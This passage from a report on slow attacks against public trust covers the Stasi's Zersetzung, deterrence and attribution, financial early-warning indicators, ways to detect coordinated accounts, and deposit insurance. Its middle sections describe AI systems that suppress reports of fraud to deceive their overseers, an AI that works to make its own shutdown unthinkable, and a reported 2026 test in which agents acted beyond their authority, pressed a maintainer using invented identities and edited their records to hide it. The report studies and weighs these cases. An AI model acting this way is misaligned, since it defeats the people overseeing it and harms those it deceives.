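| Profit-seeker | A quick gain | Days to months | Money, rented accounts | Moderate, since he needs working markets to collect |
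| Domestic faction | Power at home | One or more elections | A loyal audience, real grievances | High, since its members live there |
| AI system with its own aims | Unknown | Unknown | Speed, many copies | High while it depends on people for power and chips |

Profit-seekers are probably the most numerous potential attackers, but they have little reason to want a catastrophe. A trader who sells borrowed shares in a bank at $20 and buys them back at $12 during a panic makes $8 a share, so he has a motive to start a rumour. But he only wants one bank's shares to fall, and he needs the stock exchange and his own bank to be working when he collects. People who sell fake reviews depend on trust even more, because nobody would buy a five-star review if shoppers had stopped believing reviews. Each seller still makes reviews a little less reliable, and none gains by stopping alone, because the others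 would carry on.

A domestic faction starts with an audience that trusts it, but it may later need the institutions it attacks. A party that tells its supporters the vote count is rigged will want everyone to accept the count when it wins. That should restrain a party that expects to win again under the same rules, but not one that expects to lose every fair vote or plans to change the rules once in power.

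States can keep a campaign going after the officials who started it have retired. But the most capable states may not be the most dangerous. According to Nye's article on cyber deterrence, Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, worried less about China wrecking American infrastructure than about weaker states with nothing to lose.

### The Stasi's slow campaign

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran the best-documented campaign of slow, hidden damage to trust. They called the method *Zersetzung*, which means decomposition.

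In its early decades the Stasi arrested most of the people it considered enemies. This became awkward in the 1970s, when East Germany joined the United Nations, signed an international commitment to human rights and let in Western embassies and journalists. *Zersetzung* (2024), published by LAkD, the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, explains that the government wanted to keep persecuting its critics but look less brutal. Directive 1/76, an order from 1976, told officers how to split up opposition groups and isolate their members. The directive, available on the Stasi records archive's site Stasi-Mediathek, recommends ruining a person's reputation by mixing true, checkable facts with believable claims that nobody could refute.

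The Stasi could sometimes make its targets distrust one another with only a true fact and a hint. In November 1976 officers in Jena arrested several people they had been investigating but deliberately left another target, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators then suggested to the prisoners that he had testified against them. The prisoners had reason to suspect him, since he was free and they were not. After the government expelled them to West Germany, some of them discussed their suspicions in public, and the rumour disappeared completely only when the Stasi's files were opened.

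Victims' attempts to fight back could make things worse. In 1983 the Stasi circulated doctored pictures suggesting that a pastor in a Berlin peace group was having an affair. When she went to the police, the Stasi had them question her friends, relatives and strangers, which spread the rumour further. *Zersetzung als moderne Repressionsmaßnahme* (Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand, 2023) recounts the case of a publishing employee whom the Stasi slandered at work for more than ten years while also turning his family against each other. He learned many of the details only from his file. The paper also describes similar methods elsewhere, including a KGB campaign against the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was too prominent to arrest.

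These cases show that a patient state can destroy one person's relationships without revealing itself, but not that it could do the same to a whole society. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that *Zersetzung* had done lasting harm to about 5,000 people, or roughly one East German in 3,400. The Stasi had some 189,000 informers in 1989, about 38 for each of those people, although the informers mostly gathered information. The Stasi could also give orders to the police and influence employers, which a foreign attacker could not do.

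An attack becomes harder to keep secret as it involves more people. The Stasi answered classified advertisements in the name of the dissident Wolfgang Templin, and for weeks angry strangers came to his door expecting to buy or sell things. He kept the cards he had supposedly written to them, and as the pile grew, new visitors could see that something was odd and became easier to calm. Then he told the West German magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the Stasi gave up. A single visitor would have had no reason to doubt that Templin was a cheat. A campaign against millions of people would give them many more chances to compare their experiences.

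The method also failed in its larger purpose of protecting the East German state. Opposition groups grew during the 1980s, tens of thousands of people marched in Leipzig in October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened the following month.

The Stasi did leave lasting damage of another kind. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared places on either side of internal administrative borders, where the number of informers differed. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification, had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment. This is good evidence that a state can lower trust across a whole population for a long time. But the study concerns spying in general, and some of the distrust was justified, because neighbours really had informed on each other. Eastern Germany's banks,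 courts and elections also kept working despite the lower trust.

### Why some attackers hold back

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2016) lists four things that can discourage an attacker. It may fear punishment, or expect the target's defences to make the attack pointless. It may be so closely tied to the target that it would share the damage, which Nye calls entanglement. Or it may not want to break a norm that other states respect.

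Entanglement probably matters most for attacks on finance, because a state can own a good part of what it would be attacking. In 2008, for example, China held large amounts of American mortgage bonds. Nye argues that major states are more likely to be entangled than non-state groups. North Korea is an exception. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Safe Cyberspace* (2017), a summary of his article, points out that the country has so few links with the world economy that it would lose little through entanglement or by breaking norms.

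An attacker may also fear losing control of the attack. Nye notes that even with an ordinary cyberattack, the attackers can't be sure when it will take effect, how long it will last or how far it will spread. A panic is even harder to aim. A government that started a run on one American bank could not be sure the fear would stop before it reached the banks where its own companies kept their money.

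A state can retaliate in a different form from the attack. The United States, for example, reserves the right to answer a cyberattack with diplomatic, economic or military measures. But a threat to retaliate works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify who was responsible. Suppose a campaign is worth $10 billion to a state and retaliation would cost it $30 billion. The state does better to hold back if it is sure to be caught, but if the chance of being caught is one in four, retaliation costs it $7.5 billion on average and the campaign is worth the risk.

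When attacks are hard to attribute, one attacker's aggression can also encourage others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable clues about who attacked. Suppose two hostile states attack equally often and leave the same clues. After an attack, each is 50 percent likely to be responsible. If one begins to attack four times as often as the other, it becomes 80 percent likely to be responsible and the other 20 percent. The less active state can then attack more safely, because the other will probably be blamed.

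Baliga and colleagues find that better detection can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it reveals are hard to attribute. Deterrence can also weaken if the defender insists on too much certainty before retaliating. A government that raises its threshold from 80 to 95 percent certainty will let more attackers go unpunished. But retaliating with less certainty increases the risk of punishing the wrong party. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had traced it to a criminal gang.

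An attack on trust can also protect the attacker from retaliation, because a government may have to convince its own public of who was responsible before it can retaliate. After the attack on Sony in 2014, American officials named North Korea but tried to keep their methods secret, and many technical experts doubted them until a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks. The more an attack reduced the public's trust in its government, the harder it would be for that government to make its case.

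Concealment matters less for the other restraints. A state that would lose its own savings in a crash will lose them even if nobody discovers its role, and a well-defended bank is a poor target even for a hidden attacker. Nye thinks norms also work without reliable attribution, but this is less convincing because a state that nobody suspects keeps its reputation, though its own officials might still object.

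### How people could lose control to AI without a war

Any of these attackers could use AI as a weapon. Some researchers also worry that people could lose control of their future to AI through persuasion or false assurance, without force until perhaps the very end.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay from when the language model GPT-3 was new, describes hypothetical software that tests political messages, chooses people's news, talks to them, or coaches someone else on how to win them over. None of this requires an AI that can do everything a human can. Such software could learn from millions of conversations, while a human propagandist gets slow and unreliable feedback.

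Kokotajlo argues that small improvements in persuasion software could matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people are spreading an idea, and each persuades one other person to take over the next month, so the number stays at 1,000. If software makes them 10 percent more persuasive, almost 10,000 people will be spreading it after two years. Growth would slow as the easily persuaded ran out, and rival groups could buy the same software. Kokotajlo expects the groups with the most money and data to have the best tools, leaving fewer and stronger ideologies. A society divided between them might be too busy quarrelling to notice that its AI systems were becoming dangerous. He considers control lost once it is too late to reduce the risk, even if no AI has yet seized anything.

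Kokotajlo calls the argument speculation. He expects persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, and he gives a 5 percent chance that this problem is more important than making AI systems pursue the right goals. The later persuasion experiments support his claims about chatbots but not those about tailoring messages to individuals.

A second scenario, well known among AI safety researchers, involves false assurance rather than persuasion. AI systems run factories, invest people's savings and audit company accounts. Their work becomes too complicated for humans to check, so people judge it by results. In early scandals, AI advisers put their clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. Engineers respond by penalising the systems whenever someone later discovers a fraud, and by adding auditors and sensors.

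This works for a long time, and people grow richer. But the systems have learned to prevent reports of problems rather than the problems themselves. Eventually they take over the sensors and stop anyone who tries to interfere. The reports are still perfect when humans have lost all control. Extra auditors don't help because they have all learned to do the same.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on an online forum, describes an AI that tries to become popular. It can run only in a few large data centres, so people could shut it down if it tried to seize power. It therefore tries to make shutting it down unthinkable. It offers devoted followers something like a religion, tells more practical people that it will bring prosperity, and tells the powerful that they can't win and should join it. As its following grows, companies and politicians find it useful to support it. The public's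 values change, which also changes the limits on what AI may do.

These scenarios assume quite different things about the AI.

| Scenario | Capabilities it assumes | Goals it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tools | Software that persuades better than people can resist, unevenly shared | None in the AI; its users want to spread their views |
| Perfect reports | AI that plans far ahead and does work humans can't check, in a world where stopping means falling behind rivals | Keeping every measure of success looking good |
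| Memetic cocoon | A superhuman grasp of psychology and politics, but no quick route to greater intelligence or physical power; one AI far ahead of the rest | Surviving, and pursuing some distant aim patiently |

The memetic cocoon requires the most assumptions. The post accepts that this scenario needs a long period in which AI can sway a population but cannot take over directly. It also claims that 25 to 30 percent of the public will readily adopt fanatical new beliefs, but supports this only with a general appeal to history. A commenter objected that the scenario is also too narrow, because a company could order its AI to win people over. That version would not require the AI to have secret aims.

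The scenario of perfect reports needs less cunning at the start and has the closest historical parallel, in the mortgage ratings before 2008. But investors learned those ratings were wrong when borrowers stopped paying. To avoid being exposed in the same way, the AI systems would have to control every signal like those missed payments, which is far harder than producing a generous rating.

### Would an AI want broken institutions?

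An AI that sought power might well prefer working institutions, because it would need electricity and replacement chips from companies that expect to be paid. A banking collapse or widespread rioting could cut off these supplies, or lead frightened officials to turn the AI off. The AI in the memetic cocoon takes over institutions for much the same reason. If this objection is right, a very capable AI would have little reason to cause the kind of collapse that Albania suffered.

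An AI that depended on banks and power companies could leave them alone while undermining the regulators, auditors and journalists who might restrain it. It might, for example, persuade people that every warning about AI is either a rival's propaganda or a company's marketing. An AI could also come to depend less on people if robots took over maintaining the power stations. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might take risks that one expecting to run for longer would avoid.

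The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI would deliberately ruin a whole economy, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would damage trust selectively. It also doesn't rule out an accident, or an attack by people who use AI against a society they don't depend on.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts using seven models. In ten of those attempts, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

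In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The accounts that pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils had used a similar tactic, but that scheme took more than two years, while all of AISI's cases fell within four days.

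One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed.

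The incident shows that a current model can decide to exploit a stranger's trust with a crowd of invented people, and can carry out much of the plan by itself. It doesn't show that the model had any goal beyond finishing the exercise, such as damaging trust. A passage from AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog (Willison (2026)), leaves unclear how far the model recognised that the people it dealt with were real. The account comes almost entirely from AISI, which declined Scientific American's interview requests but planned an independent review with the research organisation METR.

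To show long-term intent, an agent would have to pursue the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks. The evidence would be stronger if doing so made the agent worse at its assigned work. The messages to other agents come closest, but they concerned the same challenge. AISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, and it sees all of them as signs of a danger from capable agents that exceed their authority during research and testing. Such an agent could seriously damage a bank or a software project during an ordinary job, but a catastrophe built up over years would require the agent, or the people using it, to keep returning to the same target.

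### How developers and the EU treat manipulation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce. The other three are help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

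AI developers disagree about whether their safety frameworks should track persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a warning threshold to its framework for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers tracked by its main framework that April, saying it would instead restrict political campaigning through its rules for customers and investigate influence operations. Rules for customers can't stop an attacker who runs a freely available model on their own computers.

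The EU's definition fits Kokotajlo's persuasion tools and the memetic cocoon fairly well. The scenario of perfect reports belongs under loss of control, because the AI deceives its supervisors without trying to change anyone's politics. An invented crowd is harder to test for than either. A developer can measure how much one conversation changes one person's opinion, but a thousand agents might each post only harmless remarks and still mislead a town about what its residents think.

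## Detecting a slow attack

An investigator who suspects a slow attack on collective trust needs to find out whether trust or credit is in danger, whether someone is coordinating the change, and if so, who. Different people hold the evidence for each question. Central banks and pollsters watch for danger, social media companies and academics look for coordination, and the police and intelligence services try to identify who is responsible. Four cases show that answering one question may not answer the others.

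| Case | Was trust or credit in danger? | Was anyone coordinating it? | Who? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mortgages, 2007 | Yes | No sign of an attacker | – |
| First Investment Bank, Bulgaria, 2014 | Yes | Probably, through anonymous messages | Not established |
| Russian posts on Twitter, 2016 | No measurable effect on views or votes | Yes | The Internet Research Agency |
| "Backfire Trump" tweets, 2018 | No sign of it | Yes | Users of a gun-control app |

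Backfire Trump was an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. An analyst who looked only for coordination would have found the app more suspicious than the mortgage market.

### Credit that outruns its trend

The credit-to-GDP gap compares a country's private debt with its past levels. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, adds up what households and non-financial businesses owe, divides it by a year's national output (GDP), and subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. If debt is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 138 percent, the gap is 12 percentage points.

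The trend is the smooth line τ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

Here yₜ is the actual ratio in quarter t. The first part penalises a line that strays from the data, and the second penalises a line that bends. The BIS sets λ at 400,000, which allows very little bending, and uses only the data available at the time.

Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018), in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, tested the gap on 30 crises. The gap had risen above 9 points at some time in the three years before 24 of them (80 percent). It also gave false alarms in about a fifth of calm periods, so the chance of a crisis once the gap passes 9 is lower than 80 percent. As a rule of thumb, Aldasoro and colleagues put it at about half. According to BIS's *Early warning indicators*, serious banking strains followed two thirds of readings above 10.

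In June 2017 the gap was 30.7 points in Hong Kong and 16.7 in China. Neither had a banking crisis in the next three years. Chinese property developers began to default in large numbers in 2021, too late to count as a success for the indicator but consistent with its tendency to signal trouble five to seven years early.

A slow attacker could exploit the way the trend is calculated. If the credit-to-GDP ratio rises by the same amount every quarter from the start of the data, the trend follows it exactly and the gap between them is zero, however large the debt becomes. Real booms are less regular, but Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that a long boom weakens the signal. The Dutch gap gave a warning from 1998 to 2004 but had stopped doing so by the time a banking crisis began in 2008, although that crisis came partly from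 abroad. An adversary could also read the published thresholds and keep the gap below them.

Funcas' *Cuando el crédito se adelanta a las crisis* (2026), a note from a Spanish research foundation, gives the gaps for ten economies at the end of 2025. Japan's was the highest at 6.8 points, while the American gap was −11.5 and the euro area's −18.4. China's had fallen to −7.7, but Funcas advises caution because the country had built up so much debt over the previous decade. The size of the gap also depends on the method. Spain's was −26.8 by the BIS's method, while the latest figure from the Bank of Spain's own method was −2.4.

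A national total can also hide a dangerous concentration of debt. Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana cost about 0.09 percent of American GDP, so it would take roughly a hundred such projects, all paid for with debt, to raise the ratio by 9 points. The BIS does count bonds and other lending from outside the banks. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (2013) found that including this lending gives better warnings than counting bank loans alone.

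### Booms in credit and prices together

Rapid credit growth is a clearer warning when asset prices are rising too. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They marked a year as dangerous if credit growth over the previous three years was in the top fifth of all cases and asset price growth was in the top third. They applied this test separately to business credit and share prices, and to household credit and house prices.

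In normal times, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7 percent. It was 45 percent after a joint boom in the business sector and 37 percent after one in the household sector. The table shows how often a crisis followed a warning and how many crises had a warning beforehand.

| Type of boom | Dangerous years followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years |
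|---|---|---|
| Business | 34 of 75 | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 42 of 114 | 21 of 44 |
| Either | 61 of 170 | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 15 of 19 | 7 of 44 |

An official who waits for both booms will usually be right but will miss most crises. Acting on either boom would catch nearly two thirds of crises, but most of the alarms would be false. The United States was in the household danger zone from 2002 to 2006, so an official who restrained lending in 2002 would have had to defend the decision for years before the crisis came. Greenwood and colleagues still argue for acting early, because doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms do far more harm than missed crises.

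Monitoring has to cover more than one country. Germany was nowhere near the danger zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in it, which raised Germany's estimated risk to 37 percent. Germany's crisis began in 2008.

None of these figures reveals intent. The closest clue is rapid growth in lending from abroad, which Aldasoro and colleagues found before 72 percent of the crises they could test. But foreign banks lend to booming countries because it is profitable, and a hostile state's money would be hard to distinguish from theirs in the total.

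### Comparing withdrawals with posts

Once depositors have started to leave, a bank can compare its hourly withdrawals with what people are posting about it. Quarterly credit figures are too infrequent to help at that point. If a false story spreads at nine o'clock and withdrawals jump at ten with no other apparent cause, the story probably contributed. But if a newspaper reported real losses at eight, that report may have caused both the posts and the withdrawals.

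Which depositors leave first can also help distinguish a rumour from a real loss. A rumour in one town's group chats should cause withdrawals there first, while news of a real loss should first alarm companies with large uninsured deposits.

Even a close match wouldn't show that anyone had planned the posts. Beall and colleagues write that the Financial Stability Board confirmed that "social media manipulation" had influenced depositors in recent runs. The findings they then describe concern online discussion, internet searches and share prices, none of which establishes manipulation. During the second run on Credit Suisse, for example, people were sharing accurate news that a main shareholder would put in no more capital.

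Beall and colleagues recommend that firms establish a baseline for what is normally said about them and watch for gradual drift. This method has the same weakness as the credit trend. If a campaign began two years ago and a bank builds its baseline from the past two years, the baseline will already include the campaign's messages.

### Linking accounts that act together

To detect coordination, researchers search for accounts that resemble each other more than unrelated accounts should. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui et al., 2020) turned this idea into a general method.

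An analyst guesses what the attackers' accounts would have in common, such as the pictures they post. She drops accounts with too few pictures to judge and scores every pair of the remaining accounts by the fraction of their pictures that both posted. If one account posted ten pictures, another posted eight, and six were the same, the pair posted 12 different pictures and scores one half. She can give popular pictures less weight, because thousands of strangers may post the same photograph of a celebrity. She keeps only the highest-scoring pairs, perhaps the top 1 percent, joins pairs that have an account in common into groups, and reads what the accounts in each group have been posting.

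In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, this method picked out 315 of 2,945 accounts. They formed three groups, one that supported the protesters and two that opposed them. Another search looked for accounts that took over each other's usernames. It found six accounts that had shared seven names, including ProTrumpMvmt and AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. Other searches looked for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order or retweeted the same messages. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists more signs of coordination, such as identical text, shared links and replies to the same post.

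Timing can reveal coordinated accounts even if their words differ. Pacheco and colleagues divided time into half-hours, looked for accounts that kept posting in the same ones, and found groups promoting cryptocurrencies. A 30-day month has 1,440 half-hours. Two unrelated accounts that each post eight times at random would share about 0.04 half-hours on average, so a pair that shares five probably has something in common. Real people sleep at night and react to the same news, which makes chance matches more likely. The search also found a good deal of ordinary spam and advertising.

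The method shows only that accounts act together, and Pacheco and colleagues say it cannot reveal intent or whether the people behind the accounts are genuine. Campaigners with an honest cause use the same hashtags on purpose, and a newspaper's "share" button produces identical posts from readers who have never met. Looking for bots isn't a substitute, because in two of the three cases the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans.

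### Whether it works against AI-written personas

Text matching was already becoming unreliable in 2020, when Pacheco and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use GPT-2, an early language model, to reword each message. They expected the hashtags to stay the same, because a campaign needs them to reach its audience. But a persona that spends months in a gardening group may not need hashtags.

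In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT. They identified the accounts because some of their posts were the chatbot's refusals, which described it as an AI language model. A more careful operator would have filtered these out, and software meant to recognise AI-written text could not reliably tell the accounts from human ones.

Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2025. They had a group of AI agents run an influence campaign in a simulated social network. Agents that only knew which others shared their goal coordinated almost as much as agents that discussed a plan and voted on it. Their claims became more alike and they amplified posts at similar times, so AI agents may leave traces of coordination even when nobody has scripted their behaviour. But this was a simulation, and an attacker who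 knew how investigators worked could tell the agents to avoid one another.

Such caution hinders an attacker most when the campaign has a deadline. Accounts that never support each other, and make different claims at different times, will struggle to create the impression of a majority before a vote that is days away. Caution hinders an attacker with three years much less, so the method is weakest against the slow campaigns that this section is about.

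The company that runs the language model may be better placed to detect an attack, since it can see one customer asking for 50 invented residents of the same town. OpenAI has used this kind of monitoring to find and ban accounts used for influence operations, but no company can monitor a model that attackers run on their own computers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in October 2026 that clear evidence for large autonomous swarms was lacking. This could mean that such swarms are rare or that nobody can detect them.

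### Why most flags are wrong

When coordinated accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are coordinated, and a detector catches 95 percent of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 950 coordinated accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 91 percent of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

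| | Coordinated | Not coordinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, under 9 percent, are correct. A platform that deleted every flagged account would silence more than ten innocent people for each coordinated account it removed. For at least half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in a thousand innocent accounts.

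A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy, it would flag about 903 of the coordinated accounts again and only 100 of the innocent ones, so 90 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. But tests often make the same mistakes, so someone has to read the posts. Members of a choir who all post about Saturday's concert, for example, would share links, pictures and timing, and three tests could wrongly flag them as easily as one.

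### What trust surveys can show

Surveys can track trust in institutions without anyone having to identify the accounts that may be attacking them. The table compares four of the best-known surveys.

| Survey | What it asks | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right | Most years |
| Gallup | How much confidence Americans have in each of a list of institutions, including banks and newspapers | Every year |
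| OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | How far people trust public institutions, from 0 to 10, and how they expect officials to behave in particular situations | Every two years |
| Edelman, a public relations firm | How far people in more than 20 countries trust business, government, the media and charities to do what is right | Every year |

Polls are slow to detect a gradual loss of trust. With 1,000 people in each poll, two results must differ by about 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If a campaign lowered trust by 1 point a year, it could run for four years before comparing the first and last polls revealed the decline, and longer if trust also moved for other reasons. A long series of polls would reveal it somewhat sooner.

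Surveys can miss a sudden crisis or register it late. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans had a good deal of confidence in banks in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023, a few months after the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Confidence fell much further in the financial crisis, from 41 percent in 2007 to 22 percent in 2009, but most of that fall came after the trouble had started.

A steady average level of trust may hide large changes in opposite directions. When the White House changes parties, supporters of the winning party trust the government more and supporters of the losing party trust it less. Similarly, an attack that turned one group against the courts could leave the average unchanged if another group had come to trust them more.

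The OECD's survey comes closest to separating earned distrust from manufactured distrust because it includes questions about how institutions behave, such as whether a public service would improve if many people complained about it. Researchers could compare the answers with what happened after real complaints. If the service usually ignores complaints, people who expect nothing are well informed. If it usually responds and people still expect nothing, someone may have misled them, or they may be remembering how it behaved ten years ago. This comparison needs data from outside the survey, and it isn't possible with general questions like Pew's and Edelman's.

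### Critical slowing down

Scientists who study lakes and climate have proposed a warning sign that doesn't depend on knowing the cause of a decline. Near a tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect they call critical slowing down. In the invented model of trust described earlier, half of a small dip disappears in about one unit of time when nothing is draining trust. When the drain is 0.08, close to the point of collapse, this takes about five units, even though trust has fallen by only a fifth.

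Analysts rarely see a recovery from one disturbance without others interfering, so they measure how closely each reading resembles the one before it. If a fraction φ of a disturbance remains at the next reading and random shocks stay the same size, the variance of the readings is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²). A rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance. The usual signs of slowing recovery are therefore rising variance and a growing resemblance between successive readings.

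Warning signs have worked under controlled conditions. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to an American lake and compared it with a nearby lake that they left alone. In 2011 they reported that warning signs had appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

Such indicators have performed poorly outside experiments. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested them on plankton data from lakes around the world and found that most did no better than chance. In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked at major stock market crashes and found no critical slowing down beforehand, although prices did become more variable. A large enough shock can also make a system collapse before it has slowed at all, as a sudden bank run might.

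The warning signs can also produce false alarms. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance often displayed the signs first. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed will therefore overestimate how reliable the signs are. A steady campaign against an institution could also cause a false alarm with no tipping point nearby, because it would push every reading in the same direction and make each one resemble the last.

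Trust surveys have too few readings for any of this. Gallup has asked about trust in institutions for about fifty years. If an analyst splits fifty annual readings in half and estimates φ for each half, the typical error is nearly 0.2, so an apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance. Daily data on deposits or posts would provide enough readings, but nobody seems to have shown that slowing in those data predicts a collapse of trust.

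### From an account to a sponsor

Attribution, or finding out who is responsible, usually takes several steps. A marketing firm may run a group of accounts for a client who works for a government or only hopes to please one. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that one team runs the accounts. If it does, she is 80 percent sure which firm employs the team, and if she is right about that, she is 60 percent sure which government paid. She should then be only 43 percent sure of all three conclusions together, even though each step seemed more likely than not.

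Academics can often show coordination but not identify the sponsor, because they see only the posts. The platform also has phone numbers, payment details and records of the devices people used, and an intelligence service may have intercepted the sponsor's messages. A government may be unwilling to publish its best evidence, as the Sony case showed.

Attackers can also plant evidence. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, but the security firm Kaspersky found that someone had forged the resemblance. The British and American governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Influence campaigns used to leave clues that were tedious to fake, such as a foreigner's grammar or a pause for another country's public holidays. An AI persona can write in any dialect and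 post on any schedule, so these clues are now weaker evidence of who is behind a campaign.

### Announcing an attack that didn't happen

Falsely announcing an attack can itself damage trust. A bank that blames enemies for rumours draws attention to the rumours, and if they turn out to be true, customers will have less reason to believe its next denial. Officials who know only that something is wrong can at least avoid claiming to know who did it.

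In October 2020, 51 former American intelligence officials wrote that the release of emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement, but this caveat got much less attention than their suspicion. No such evidence has emerged since, and newspapers later authenticated thousands of the emails. The letter gave Republicans a good reason to doubt later warnings about Russia, including accurate ones.

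When the Federal Communications Commission's website failed in May 2017, during its consultation on net neutrality, the commission said that attackers had deliberately flooded the site with traffic. Its inspector general found the following year that there had been no such attack. The comedian John Oliver had asked his viewers to send in comments, and the site couldn't handle the number who did. While the commission was mistaking citizens for attackers, millions of comments under false names were reaching the same consultation.

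## Safeguards for banks, markets and reputation systems

A saver whose money is insured can ignore a rumour about her bank without finding out whether it is true or who started it. This matters because a run can empty a bank in hours, while an investigation may take months. Officials can also use most financial safeguards before they know whether they face an attack or an ordinary panic.

### What deposit insurance does and what it costs

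In Diamond's example of a hundred depositors, withdrawing early pays 1.28 and waiting pays 1.81 if nobody panics. Suppose the government promises to make up any shortfall, so that people who wait get 1.81 whatever the others do. A depositor who doesn't need cash should then wait even if she expects everyone else to run. Only the 25 who need cash withdraw early, so the bank can pay the other 75 itself and the promise costs the government nothing.

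In practice, deposit insurance has a limit. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank. About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit. Suppose a firm keeps $3 million in a bank to pay wages. If the bank failed and depositors got back 80 percent of their uninsured money, the firm would lose $550,000. If moving the money costs $1,000 in staff time, the firm should move it once it thinks the chance of failure is above about 0.2 percent, so a rumour it almost entirely disbelieves could be enough.

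Partial deposit insurance still leaves small savers with a reason to run. When customers queued outside Northern Rock in 2007, the British scheme covered the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. Someone with £20,000 in the bank could have lost £1,800 if it had failed.

Insurance also gives depositors less reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank can make either safe loans that will be worth $103 or risky loans that are equally likely to be worth $115 or $85. The risky loans are worth $3 less on average. The table shows what the bank's owners have left after repaying insured depositors.

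| | Owners put in $5, depositors $95 | Owners put in $20, depositors $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $8 | $23 |
| Risky loans | $20 or nothing, $10 on average | $35 or $5, $20 on average |

Owners with only $5 at stake do better with the risky loans, because half the time the insurer bears a $10 loss. Owners with $20 at stake prefer the safe loans. Real banks seem to behave somewhat like this. Deniz Anginer, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu found in 2014 that banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk in the years before the 2008 crisis but were safer during it.

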